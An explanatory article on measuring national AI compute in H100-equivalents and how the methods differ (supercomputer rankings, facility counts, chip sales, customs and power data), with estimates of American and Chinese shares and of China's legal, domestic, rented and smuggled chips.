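# National AI compute gaps and what they mean for military and civilian AI

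## What compute is and what a national gap consists of

Compute is the processing capacity used to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. It comes from specialised chips, which companies install by the thousand in data centres. The United States has treated compute as a strategic resource since at least October 2022, when it began to restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China. According to *AI chips*, a page of findings from the research organisation Epoch AI, about 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. A national compute gap is the difference between the compute a country can use and either what a rival has or what the country's own plans require. Measuring the gap requires a common unit for very different chips and a rule for deciding which chips belong to which country.

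### AI chips and FLOP/s

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, and running it means multiplying and adding those numbers in huge batches. An AI chip is a processor built for this work, able to do thousands of calculations at once where an ordinary processor does a few. The best-known examples are Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium and Huawei's Ascend. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* estimates that the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by late 2025, about half of them Nvidia's. The chips are expensive (Nvidia's H100 cost $34,000 when it came out in 2022), and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all the leading ones.

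Engineers measure a chip's speed in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), where one operation is a single multiplication or addition. The H100 has a peak speed of 1,979 teraFLOP/s, or nearly two thousand trillion operations per second, when it works with 8-bit numbers. A FLOP/s figure means little without the number format. A chip stores each value in a fixed number of binary digits (bits), and as a rough rule, halving the bits doubles the speed but makes the arithmetic less precise.

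### The H100-equivalent

Analysts convert every chip into H100-equivalents (H100e) because a simple count would treat a 2020 model as equal to one several times as fast. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides a chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's and multiplies the result by the number of chips.

The GPU in Nvidia's GB200 systems, for example, belongs to Blackwell, the generation after the H100's. Its peak speed is about 5,000 teraFLOP/s, compared with 1,979 for the H100, so it counts as 2.53 H100e. A standard rack of 72 comes to about 182 H100e, and a hall with 10,000 of these GPUs comes to about 25,300.

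A newer chip is not always more powerful. Amazon's Trainium2, which went into service in late 2024, has a peak of 1,299 teraFLOP/s and counts as 0.66 H100e. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) estimates that some 600,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips from 2025 add up to about 460,000 H100e, or about 0.77 H100e each.

The H100e unit measures only a chip's peak theoretical speed. A chip running a model must also hold the model in memory and read from it quickly, and memory often limits how fast the chip can work. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, compares chips by how many requests they could serve at once when running AI agents, which are models that work through long tasks on their own. Between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, the world's capacity for this work grew 4.6-fold, while its peak 8-bit speed grew only 2.6-fold. *Совокупная мощность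 ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian-language account, reports that Nvidia's GB300, a later Blackwell chip, has eight times the capacity of the older H200 on this index, although its lead in peak speed is far smaller. The index is also a theoretical figure, and in a test with the model Kimi K3 the GB300 reached only about half the predicted throughput. Even so, a country whose stock is mostly older chips is probably further behind in running agents than its H100e total suggests.

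### Clusters, data centres and megawatts

The largest models are too big for one chip, so operators put several chips in a server and join many servers with a fast network. The joined servers form a cluster, which can work on a single job. A data centre houses one or more clusters along with their power supply and cooling.

The industry usually measures the size of a data centre in megawatts (millions of watts) rather than chips, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives figures for converting between the two. Including each chip's share of the server and surrounding equipment, an H100 draws about 1,450 watts and a GB200 GPU about 2,090. A megawatt therefore runs roughly 690 H100s or 480 GB200 GPUs. Each GB200 GPU is equivalent to 2.53 H100s, so those 480 provide about 1,210 H100e, or about three quarters more compute for the same power. Relying on older chips is therefore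 a greater disadvantage for a country short of power than for one with power to spare.

A data centre's megawatt figure may refer to IT power, which covers only the computing equipment, or to facility power, which also includes cooling and electrical losses. Epoch AI's documentation puts facility power at 1.1 to 1.7 times IT power, so a site with 100 MW of IT power may draw 110 to 170 MW from the grid. The chips alone use less than the IT power. Business Today's *Hidden AI cost*, reporting on Stanford University's AI Index for 2026, gives 29.6 gigawatts for the world's AI data centres in late 2025, of which the chips used 11.8.

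Power is often the only number a company or government will publish, so analysts estimate compute from it. OpenAI disclosed 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 but no chip count. Epoch AI inferred about 1.74 million H100e from that figure and the mix of chips Nvidia was selling, with a 90% range of 1.25 to 2.19 million. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud spending gave 1.64 million. The estimates are close, but the range is wide enough to matter when comparing countries by their announced gigawatts.

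### Training and inference

Training is the computation that produces a model from data. It runs in many steps. In each one, every chip processes its own slice of the data, and then the chips combine their results before the next step starts. One slow connection delays every chip, so developers want the chips for a big training run in one place, on one very fast network. They can divide a run between sites, but that requires expensive links and much extra engineering.

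This is why the size of the largest single site gets so much attention. Epoch AI finds that the record size has doubled every seven months since August 2024. In September 2024 the largest site was xAI's Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis, with about 100,000 H100 equivalents (H100e). Meta's Prometheus site had reached about 760,000 by late May 2026, and by November Epoch AI listed Colossus 2, also in Tennessee, as the largest in the world. How much a bigger cluster improves a model is disputed.

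Inference is running a finished model to answer a request or drive an agent. Each request needs a server, or at most a rack, and is independent of other requests, so an operator can spread the work over dozens of sites, put some of them close to users, and add capacity gradually. Inference can also use older chips that are no longer used to train frontier models. Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between the release of a leading chip and the last frontier model trained on it, and such chips stay in wide use afterwards.

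Two countries with the same total compute can therefore differ in what they can do with it. Suppose each has 200,000 H100e, one in a single cluster and the other spread across forty sites of 5,000. They could serve about the same number of chatbot users, but only the first could readily use all its compute for one training run.

### How much there is, and how fast it grows

In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world total at more than 15 million H100e. In May, its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* put it at about 20 million. Little of the difference comes from chips sold in the four months between the two publications, because the May figure counts sales only to the end of December 2025. The same analysis estimates that about 16 million H100e had been sold by the end of September 2025.

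Those are chips sold, and a chip takes time to install. About 16 million H100e were running at the end of 2025 if the delay is one quarter, or about 12 million if it is two.

Li's growth estimate, the newest, runs to mid-2026. Applying its 2.6-fold rise in peak speed to the 12 million H100e sold by mid-2025 gives about 31 million sold by mid-2026. The total has risen since then. In the third quarter, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of the TPUs it produces for Google, which Epoch AI counts as 2 million H100e.

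Published growth rates differ partly because some describe the total stock of chips and others the new chips added each quarter. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* found that the stock has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that quarterly additions had grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, doubling every nine months, down from roughly sixfold growth in 2023. Growth has slowed in both series from a very high starting rate.

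Nearly all of these numbers come from one organisation, which estimates them from company revenues, chip prices and analysts' reports because most chipmakers do not publish their sales. Most of its ranges extend by a factor of about 1.5 on either side of the central estimate. Stanford's AI Index gives 17.1 million H100e for early 2026, but it probably uses the same data and so is not an independent check, because its growth rate of 3.3 times a year is the same as Emberson's.

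### Whose compute it is

"A country's compute" can mean the chips on its soil, the chips its companies own, or the chips its users can reach. For many data centres, these definitions give different answers. A campus at Sines, Portugal, had about 32,000 H100e in April 2026, with plans for some 470,000 by late 2027. Epoch AI lists Nscale, a British company, as the owner and Microsoft as the user. The compute is Portuguese by location, British by ownership, and American by use, if Microsoft counts as the user rather than the customers it chooses to serve from there. A Portuguese laboratory may have no better access to those chips than a Canadian one.

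A large data centre that the Emirati company G42 is building for OpenAI in the United Arab Emirates is a slightly different case, because its location and ownership are both Emirati and only its use is foreign.

Most available statistics measure only one meaning of national compute. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns rented chips to the cloud company, not the tenant, so the compute that OpenAI and Anthropic use appears under Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon and others. On this basis, Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. These figures don't measure how much compute is in the United States, since the companies also build abroad.

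Counts by location have the opposite fault. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) points out that a system's location does not determine who uses it, because customers rent many systems remotely. For example, Epoch AI's estimate of chips smuggled into China leaves out the cloud compute that Chinese customers rent elsewhere. Of the three measures, use is the closest to what a country can do, but it is the hardest to observe because rental contracts are mostly private.

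Under any of these definitions, a national total also includes much compute that is not used for advanced AI models. Google owned about a quarter of the world's compute at the end of 2025. Roughly half of that went to its cloud business, and its main AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, shared the rest with work such as recommendation systems. Epoch AI estimates that the five AI developers with the most compute together used less than half of the world's total at that time. A government that planned to draw on a large national total for its own projects would have to take many of the chips from their current users.

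### Two kinds of gap

A country's gap with a rival is relative, so it can widen even if the country loses no compute. With the world's compute growing 2.6 times a year, a country that held 10% of it and bought no more chips would hold less than 4% a year later. To keep its 10%, it would have to expand as fast as the world total every year. The relative gap matters when the concern is competition, such as who can train the strongest model first or run more agents in a conflict.

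A gap against a country's own needs depends on what its companies, researchers and armed forces want to run, regardless of how much compute other countries have. A small state with modest plans may have no such gap. The United States has by far the most compute but still has one. The heads of most major AI companies have said publicly that they want more chips than they can get, and Epoch AI noted in May 2026 that the hourly price of renting a GPU had risen about 30% that year.

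A country's compute needs are harder to estimate than its stock. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, made an estimate for China in 2026. It added up the workloads (chatbots, business services, recommendation algorithms, video generation, surveillance) and arrived at 237,000 H100e running constantly. If chips are assumed to be busy 55% of the time, the same work takes about 431,000. Training takes another 128,000, which brings the minimum to around 558,000.

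The last step has the largest effect. ChinaTalk assumes that only 20% of the country's chips are working at any moment, because the others are in reserve, in transit, between jobs or not yet fully online, which gives a total of 2.8 million H100e. Its range for that share is 10% to 30%, which gives totals from 5.6 million down to 1.9 million. A country with those workloads and a million H100e would have nearly twice the minimum but just over a third of the central estimate. The method also counts only existing workloads, so it misses demand that goes unmet because chips are scarce.

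## How a country's share of world compute is calculated

Since 2025, analysts have estimated China's share of the world's AI compute at between just over 5% and about 15%, and the American share at between 67% and 78%. They have no register of chips, so they work from other records: a public ranking of supercomputers, news about individual sites, chipmakers' sales, customs declarations, the power capacity of data centres, and lists of places where cloud companies rent out chips. Each record misses a different set of chips, which explains much of the disagreement. Analysts also measure compute in different units, which explains a good part of the rest.

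### The Top500 list

The Top500 has ranked the world's fastest supercomputers since 1993. Owners run a standard test called LINPACK, which measures how fast a machine solves a large set of linear equations, and submit the score. A country's share is the sum of its machines' scores divided by the total for the list. The World Bank did this calculation by income group for June 2025 and found that high-income countries hosted 86% of the systems and 97% of the total capacity.

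That leaves at most 3% of capacity for everyone else, including China, which the World Bank counts as a middle-income country. Every other method gives China a larger share. Chinese owners stopped submitting machines in 2022, presumably to reduce scrutiny and avoid American sanctions, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. Cloud companies also have little reason to submit theirs, because a LINPACK run ties up a valuable machine and its engineers.

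LINPACK is also a poor measure of AI performance because it uses 64-bit numbers, while AI models run on 16-bit, 8-bit or sometimes 4-bit numbers. AI chips have circuits that are fast only in these shorter formats. Japan's Fugaku, which has no GPUs, scores almost 80% as high as Microsoft's Eagle on LINPACK, but its peak speed at 8 bits is about 15% of Eagle's. Shares calculated from the Top500 therefore overstate the AI compute of countries that invested in scientific machines and understate that of countries whose companies built AI clusters.

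### Counting facilities

*Trends in AI Supercomputers*, by Konstantin Pilz and three colleagues, presents a dataset of AI supercomputers, which it defines as groups of AI chips on one continuous campus that could support large-scale training. A system qualifies only if it had at least 1% of the performance of the leading AI supercomputer when it opened. In March 2025 the leader was xAI's Colossus, with 200,000 chips, so the threshold was about 2,000 H100 equivalents. The threshold was below 1,000 until August 2024.

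The rule keeps the work manageable, but it leaves out small clusters, which may make up most of a small country's compute. In March 2025, a country could have added fifty sites of 1,500 H100e each (75,000 H100e) without raising its total in the dataset.

To find systems, the team ran automated Google searches for phrases such as "AI supercomputer" over successive 12-day windows from 2019 to early 2025. The searches returned more than 20,000 websites. A language model extracted system names and chip counts from them, and the team checked the candidates by hand. They added systems from company announcements, Top500 machines with AI chips, and systems that two Chinese-language analysts found in China and Hong Kong. After removing planned sites, possible duplicates and doubtful cases, they had 470 systems. They multiplied the number of chips in each system by the chips' peak speed, then added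 up the results by the country where each system is located.

In March 2025 the United States had about 75% of the total performance and China about 15%.

The team estimates that the dataset covers only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. Its confirmed systems contain 1.2 million chips, or 9% to 12.5% of the 9.6 to 13.1 million produced according to public estimates. A comparison with the chips that eight large companies reportedly own gives coverage of 14% to 16%.

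A small sample can still give the right shares if it covers the same proportion everywhere, but this one's coverage varies widely by company. It has 43% of Meta's reported chips, 3% of those of ByteDance (the Chinese owner of TikTok), and none of Apple's or Tencent's. The team argues that the country shares are sound because they checked them against other data, but they found a reliable national total only for China, from the market research firm IDC. The dataset contained 10% of that total at the end of 2023 and 20% at the end of 2024. If it held 20% of China's compute but only 10% of everyone else's, China's real share was about 8%, not 15%.

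The team also warns that adding one system can noticeably change the distribution. Colossus alone makes up about a sixth of the 16-bit performance in the dataset, and without it the American share would be about 70%. China's share in the dataset rose from about 20% in 2019 to about 40% at the start of 2022 before falling back, but the researchers are not sure that the rise was real.

Epoch AI has kept adding to the dataset. Visuals for Humans' *Compute Power by Geography*, which charts a later edition with 482 systems of known location and performance, puts the United States at 77.6% and China at 10.8%. US Federal Reserve staff (2026) also use Epoch AI's data but treat the Chinese figures as lower bounds. They left China out of their chart of planned clusters because too little information about its projects is public.

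### The same systems in two units

The 75% and 15% are shares of 16-bit performance. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* also gives national totals in H100e, and the gap between the two countries depends heavily on the unit used.

| March 2025 | 16-bit FLOP/s | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 9.1 × 10²⁰ | 850,000 |
| China | 1.9 × 10²⁰ | 110,000 |
| European Union | 5.6 × 10¹⁹ | 50,000 |
| US total divided by China's | 4.8 | 7.7 |
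| US total divided by the EU's | 16 | 17 |

Both columns describe the same machines. The paper's text gives the American total as "almost 9 times larger" than China's, but neither column produces that ratio. For the ratio to be 9, China's total would have to be about 94,000 H100e instead of 110,000, and rounding can't explain that difference. The text's comparison with the EU (17 times) matches the H100e column. Anyone quoting the paper on the US and China should therefore use 4.8 or 7.7 and name the unit.

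The two ratios differ because of number precision. An H100 has a peak speed of about 990 teraFLOP/s with 16-bit numbers and twice that with 8-bit numbers. To convert a system to H100e, the team took its speed at the lowest precision its chips support, down to 8 bits, and divided by the H100's 8-bit speed. A chip that matches the H100 at 16 bits but has no faster 8-bit mode therefore counts as only half an H100e.

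Most of the Chinese performance in the dataset comes from chips like the second one, which run no faster at 8 bits than at 16. If every Chinese chip doubled its speed at 8 bits, China's 16-bit total would convert to about 190,000 H100e. If none did, it would convert to about 96,000. The published figure is 110,000, which implies that about 85% of China's performance comes from chips with no 8-bit gain. The same calculation for the United States gives about 15%.

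Some of these Chinese chips may lack a fast 8-bit mode, and for them the H100e figure is fair. But the dataset often has only a reported total speed for a Chinese system, with no chip type, and Chinese announcements often leave out the precision. In those cases there may be no 8-bit speed to use, and H100e understates the system. If all the Chinese chips could double their speed at 8 bits, the American lead would be 4.4 to 1. The real 8-bit ratio for these systems is probably between 4.4 to 1 and 7.7 to 1.

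Neither 16-bit nor 8-bit speed suits the whole period, because developers trained models mainly with 32-bit numbers until the late 2010s, then with 16-bit numbers, and are now moving to 8-bit. The team used 16-bit speed for its trends because 8-bit speed would make systems from the early 2020s look more useful than they were. Epoch AI's later counts of chip sales and owners use 8-bit speed, or 16-bit speed for chips with no 8-bit mode. The H100e column treats chips with no 8-bit mode the same way.

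Peak speed in either format can also understate the performance of chips with good memory. Nvidia's H20, designed for sale in China under American export controls, has about a seventh of the H100's peak speed but runs some inference work about as well. Public estimates put H20 production at a million chips, but the dataset's confirmed systems include none.

### Allocating chip sales to owners

Another method starts from chip sales, which avoids searching for sites. Epoch AI takes its estimate of the chips that Nvidia, Google, AMD, Huawei and Amazon have delivered since 2022 and divides it among owners, using vendors' disclosures, financial filings, analysts' estimates and press reports of large purchases. It then simulates many plausible values for the total and for each buyer's share, and publishes the median with a range from the 5th to the 95th percentile.

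Chinese companies together owned just over 5% of the world's compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (April 2026). Their share has fallen over time, and it was smaller than that of any one of the largest American hyperscalers. The five American hyperscalers together owned 71%.

China is the only country with its own category in these data. Chinese companies and the five hyperscalers account for about 76% of compute. The other 24% belongs to a mixed group of American firms such as CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, and cloud companies, businesses and laboratories around the world. The American-owned share is therefore between 71% and 95%, depending on how much of the mixed group is American, and the method gives no figure for the EU, Japan or India. Projects that Nvidia calls "sovereign AI", which foreign governments support, made up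 around 15% of its AI sales in 2025, but Epoch AI notes that companies rather than states seem to own most of them.

The method counts chips by owner, so chips that Chinese companies rent abroad count for the foreign owner. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that these rented chips provide about a fifth of China's compute. China's 5% share also excludes smuggled chips. Adding Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 H100e for those would raise the share to a little over 8%.

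The count also runs ahead of working compute, since chips take time to install. The difference is largest for buyers that are expanding fast.

A country whose chips are less efficient than average has a larger share of world compute when the share is measured in power rather than peak speed. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, a projection of Europe's place in AI, measures Epoch AI's ownership data in gigawatts and puts China's share at around 11%. If that figure covers the same chips as the 5% share of peak speed, China's chips deliver about half as much peak speed per watt as the world average.

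Counts by use are less complete. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers five developers, all belonging to American companies. Its median estimates for December 2025 add up to 6.1 million H100e, about 30% of all the compute sold by then. ChinaTalk's estimate of 2.8 million H100e for China is also partly a count by use, because it includes chips rented abroad.

### Customs records

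Most AI chips cross at least one border between the factory and the data centre, and customs offices record the shipments. In October 2026 Epoch AI published a database of AI chip imports that combines these records with data on domestic production, because chips that a country makes and installs at home never pass through customs. According to the resulting figures in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself.

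Banyan Hill's investment newsletter, *Chart of the Week*, reports yearly figures from the same data. The United States received 60% to 63% of new compute each year from 2022 to 2024, about 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026. About 6 million H100e had been sold by the end of 2024, another 14 million were sold in 2025, and about 11 million were sold in the first half of 2026. Weighting the shares by these amounts gives 72%, which matches the overall share.

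The newsletter also reports that China received 18% of the world's AI chips by number but less than 10% of the compute. China's share therefore looks nearly twice as large when measured by number of chips instead of compute.

Raw customs data can give a very different picture, because the standard trade categories are much broader than AI chips. *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows* (2026), from the trade-data platform OEC, uses the code for processors and controllers as a stand-in for AI chips. World imports under that code came to $304 billion in 2023, with 20.2% going to Hong Kong, 17.3% to China and only 4.9% to the United States. But the code includes processors for many kinds of electronics, and it excludes AI chips imported inside finished servers, which have a different code. To estimate compute from these records, analysts must separate AI hardware from everything else, and the national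 shares depend on how accurately they do so.

Shipments also pass through intermediate countries, and the two sides of a trade may record it differently. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. An analyst who relies on Malaysia's records would place about $3 billion of servers in the wrong country. The problem may extend beyond Malaysia. In ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand*, the former American official Chris McGuire says that Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia ranked among the world's top eight buyers of AI chips from abroad, relative to the size of their economies. He attributes this largely to demand that moved there from China.

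Customs data come closest to showing where chips are, but they do not identify who owns a chip or who uses it after delivery. If an owner later moves a chip to another country unofficially, it may still count toward the first country's total.

### Data-centre power

Power capacity is easier to find in public records than chip counts, because a large data centre needs permits and a grid connection. For *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization*, Xie, Bistline and colleagues (2026) built an inventory of 9,946 data centres from permits, grid records, company statements and other public evidence. They then had to decide which were for AI.

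The estimate starts with 451 candidate facilities, 181 of which have direct evidence of AI hardware or purpose-built AI infrastructure. A statistical model trained on those 181 identifies similar sites by power capacity, heat per rack, type of cooling and size. Confirmed sites count in full. Each borderline site is classified 5,000 times with small random changes, and it counts in proportion to how often it is classified as AI. A 100 MW site that qualified in 3,000 runs would add 60 MW.

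This gave 13.8 GW of AI-oriented capacity worldwide for 2024, of which 9.2 GW (67%) was in the United States, including 1.9 GW in Texas. Announced plans would bring the world total to 48.5 GW by 2030, with 35.3 GW (73%) in the United States, 2.5 GW (5%) in China and 1.4 GW (3%) in the United Kingdom.

The projection of China's 2030 capacity is almost certainly too low, because it is less than China probably had in 2025. The world's AI data centres had 29.6 GW of capacity in late 2025, and Europe 2031's 11% share for China gives it about 3 GW of that. The method depends on what operators and governments disclose, and China discloses little.

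Two other features of the method can distort the shares. Once a site with both AI and ordinary servers qualifies, its full capacity counts, because the weight measures the strength of the evidence, not how much of the electricity AI uses. A megawatt of old chips also counts the same as a megawatt of new ones.

### Public cloud regions

A company that cannot buy its own AI chips can rent them from a cloud provider. Providers group their data centres into regions, such as Frankfurt or Mumbai, and publish which chips customers can rent in each. In 2025, researchers at the University of Oxford and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, both used this information to map AI compute by location.

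*The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's International Telecommunication Union (ITU), summarises the Oxford results. Only 32 countries host data centres with the compute needed for advanced AI development, and more than 150 have none. India has at least five of these data centres and Japan at least four, while Africa and South America have almost none. American and Chinese companies operate more than 90% of the data centres that other organisations use for AI work.

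The ITU also reports that the United States, China and the European Union account for "over half" of the most powerful data centres. In the facility count, the same three have about 95% of the 16-bit performance. The two shares differ so much because a count of sites gives a site with a few thousand chips the same weight as one with several hundred thousand. India's lead over Japan is therefore weak evidence that it has more compute.

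The method also leaves out any cluster that a company or government keeps for itself, including Meta's and nearly all military systems. But it shows where a business or university can rent AI chips in its own country, which matters to customers who are not allowed to send their data abroad. It does not show who has legal control over a foreign company's site in the country.

### Why the shares differ

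The estimates for the United States are fairly close, allowing for their different dates. The power method gives 67% for 2024, when about 60% of new compute was going to the United States, while the customs figure of 72% includes the sharp rise of 2025 and 2026. The facility count gives 75% for March 2025, but Colossus accounts for about five points of that. All three methods count compute by location. The five hyperscalers' 71% measures ownership, leaving out American owners such as CoreWeave and including the hyperscalers' data centres abroad, so its closeness to the customs figure is a coincidence.

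China's shares are harder to reconcile. Part of the fall from 15% to 10% comes from the change of unit. Among the three totals in the table above, China has 16% of the 16-bit performance but 11% of the H100e. Part of it is probably a real decline, since the United States took a growing share of new chips after early 2025.

Smuggled chips probably explain some of the difference between China's 10% share by customs data and its share of just over 5% by ownership. The ownership figure excludes them, but at least some appear in China's import records, as the mismatch with Malaysia suggests. Adding smuggled chips would bring the ownership figure to a little over 8%. Both counts include China's own chips, so those do not explain the difference. The rest may come from the different periods (the customs data run to June 2026 and the ownership data to December 2025) or from errors in either count.

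China's share by location seems most reasonably put at about 8% to 11% on current evidence. The 5% figure is correct only for chips that Chinese companies bought through official channels, and the 15% figure is old and probably too high.

### Shares of other countries

For other countries the figures are older or are projections. In the March 2025 facility count, the European Union had 50,000 H100e, just under 5% of the total 16-bit performance. Because the dataset's coverage is low, the real total was probably 250,000 to 500,000 H100e. The Sines campus in Portugal alone would nearly reach the top of that range if it goes to plan. Europe 2031 projects that Europe will have 21 GW by 2031, and that Europe's share will be smaller than the roughly 11% projected for all countries outside Europe, the United States and China.

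The United Kingdom had very little AI capacity in 2024. Xie and colleagues project that its AI data centres will use 8.1 TWh of electricity in 2030, 28 times as much as in 2024. That implies they used about 0.3 TWh in 2024, or 0.5% of the world total, and that their share will be about 3% in 2030. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* describes the UK, Germany and Japan as now having marginal roles, although Japan was once a leader in public supercomputing.

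Canada's share in 2024 was probably around 1% or less. In the power inventory, North America had 9.3 GW of AI-oriented capacity and the United States had 9.2 GW of that, which leaves about 0.1 GW for Canada and the rest of the region.

Most of the numbers for the Gulf states and India are announcements. Europe 2031 lists projects of 5 GW in the United Arab Emirates, 3.5 GW in Saudi Arabia, 5 GW in India and 3.6 GW in Canada. The Emirati plan alone equals more than a third of the AI-oriented capacity that the power inventory found worldwide in 2024. Europe 2031 acknowledges that multi-gigawatt projects in these countries may be more likely to fail than those in the United States or Europe. It mentions plans for data centres of several hundred megawatts in Australia but gives no share for the country. Rankings should not mix announced gigawatts with running chips, because a country can announce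 a site years before it has the power or the chips to fill it.

### Which method answers which question

| Question | Method | Latest result | Main distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the fastest scientific supercomputers? | Top500 list | High-income countries have 97% of capacity (June 2025) | Entry is voluntary, China stopped submitting in 2022, and the test uses 64-bit numbers |
| Where are the largest known AI systems? | Facility count | US about 75%, China about 15% (March 2025, 16-bit) | Covers 10–20% of capacity and leaves out small clusters |
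| Whose companies own the chips? | Sales allocated by owner | Five US hyperscalers 71%, Chinese companies just over 5% (end of 2025) | Ignores location and rental, and leaves out smuggled chips |
| In which country have the chips ended up? | Customs and production records | US 72%, China about 10% (2022 to mid-2026) | Broad trade codes and shipments through third countries |
| Where is the power capacity for AI? | Data-centre inventory | US 67% (2024) | Depends on disclosure and ignores chip efficiency |
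| Where can customers rent AI chips? | Public cloud regions | 32 countries (2025) | Counts sites regardless of size and leaves out private clusters |

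## How much compute China has

Nobody has a firm figure for how much compute China has, though arguments over American export controls depend heavily on it. Cloud companies do not disclose who rents their chips, and smugglers do not report their sales. Analysts therefore either add up the chips that Chinese companies could have obtained or work backwards from the AI services that China runs. Their totals in 2026 range from about 1.2 million to about 6 million H100e. The totals differ partly because some leave out smuggled or rented chips, and partly because China's stock grew quickly during the year.

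### Adding up the chips

In April 2026 Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk counted the chips available to Chinese companies in four groups.

| Source of chips | Central estimate (H100e) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
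| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The estimate for legal imports is the most certain, because Nvidia and AMD are listed companies whose filings include much information about their sales to China. Before the first American controls in October 2022, Chinese buyers took about 198,000 of Nvidia's A100s. Nvidia then designed the A800 and H800 to comply with the controls. These chips had slower links between chips but almost the same arithmetic speed as the originals, so the 116,000 H800s that China bought count as 116,000 H100e. The United States restricted both chips a year after the first controls, and Nvidia switched to the much slower H20. China bought about 1.5 million H20s, which add only 224,000 H100e. Because the H20 is good at inference, the legal total understates how useful these chips are for that work.

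Huawei supplies more than three quarters of the compute from Chinese-made chips, with about 600,000 Ascend 910B and 650,000 Ascend 910C chips. Alibaba's chip subsidiary T-Head comes second with 470,000 chips, but they are so much slower that they add only 70,500 H100e. Zakaria is unsure whether Chinese chips reach their rated speed in practice.

Chips rented abroad were the hardest to count. Zakaria set a plausible range for each known cluster that serves Chinese companies, added an allowance for undiscovered clusters, and ran a simulation over all the ranges. He also asked the four largest American cloud companies what share of their compute serves Chinese firms, but none told him.

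The published range for the total runs almost exactly from the sum of the four low ends (1.75 million) to the sum of the four high ends (4.8 million). But the four estimates are unlikely to all be too high, or all too low, at once. If their errors are independent, the 90% range is closer to 2.2 to 4 million. Smuggled and rented chips together account for about three quarters of the uncertainty.

### Estimating the smuggled chips

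The most detailed study of chip smuggling is Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). It estimates the volume separately at two points, when chips leave legitimate supply chains outside China and when buyers inside China get them, usually from dealers.

Epoch AI collected diversion cases from indictments and press investigations in 2024 and 2025, which total about 282,000 H100e. Two cases make up nearly 90% of that. American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers, or about 141,000 H100e. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had tens of thousands fewer chips in its Malaysian data centres than it had imported. Epoch AI counts that case as up to 111,000 H100e.

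Epoch AI lowers these figures because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China. It then raises the result to allow for smuggling that nobody has detected. A simplified version of the calculation uses one value for each step:

1. Three quarters of the Supermicro chips, half of the Megaspeed chips and all the rest come to about 190,000 H100e.
2. If 80% of the reporting is accurate, about 150,000 remain.
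3. If investigators and journalists have found a quarter of all smuggling, the true total is about 610,000.

Epoch AI's full simulation gives a median of 530,000 and a 90% range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Varying the detection rate alone can produce nearly all of that range. Epoch AI puts the rate between 10% and 80%, and using those values in step 3 gives 1.5 million and 190,000. It chose its central value of 25% partly by analogy with the detection rates it cites for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%), not from data on chip smuggling.

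Epoch AI's second estimate, based on resale, multiplies the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each sells in a year. Selling these chips is legal inside China, so dealers advertise and reporters can find them. The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 in 2024, and the New York Times found nearly 100. Epoch AI used a range of 38 to 150 dealers for that year, mostly selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips each, and assumed that about 82% of smuggled chips go through dealers. The median estimate is 700,000 H100e, with a 90% range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

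Epoch AI averaged the two results, giving more weight to the diversion estimate, and reached a median of 660,000 H100e with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Averaging narrows the range, which is justified only if the two sets of evidence are independent. They overlap somewhat, because some of the same chips probably appear in both.

ChinaTalk's estimate of 452,000 is lower mainly because of the chip models it assumes. Epoch AI thinks about half the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells, which count as roughly 2.5 H100e each. Both figures could change quickly as new cases emerge. The Supermicro indictment raised Zakaria's median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000.

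### Working back from China's AI services

Zakaria's colleague Nick Corvino produced ChinaTalk's workload-based estimate, which also came to about 2.8 million H100e. He published it the day after Zakaria's article, and the two had not shared their numbers before finishing.

Business use of AI models is the largest item in Corvino's inference total, at about 50,000 H100e. He set it at 40% of the American level, which he estimated partly from OpenAI's figures on its heaviest customers. Some 300 million casual users need only about 1,000 H100e in total. He put government surveillance, military-related work and industrial systems at 45,000 H100e, but said he trusted this figure least because military use leaves almost no public trace.

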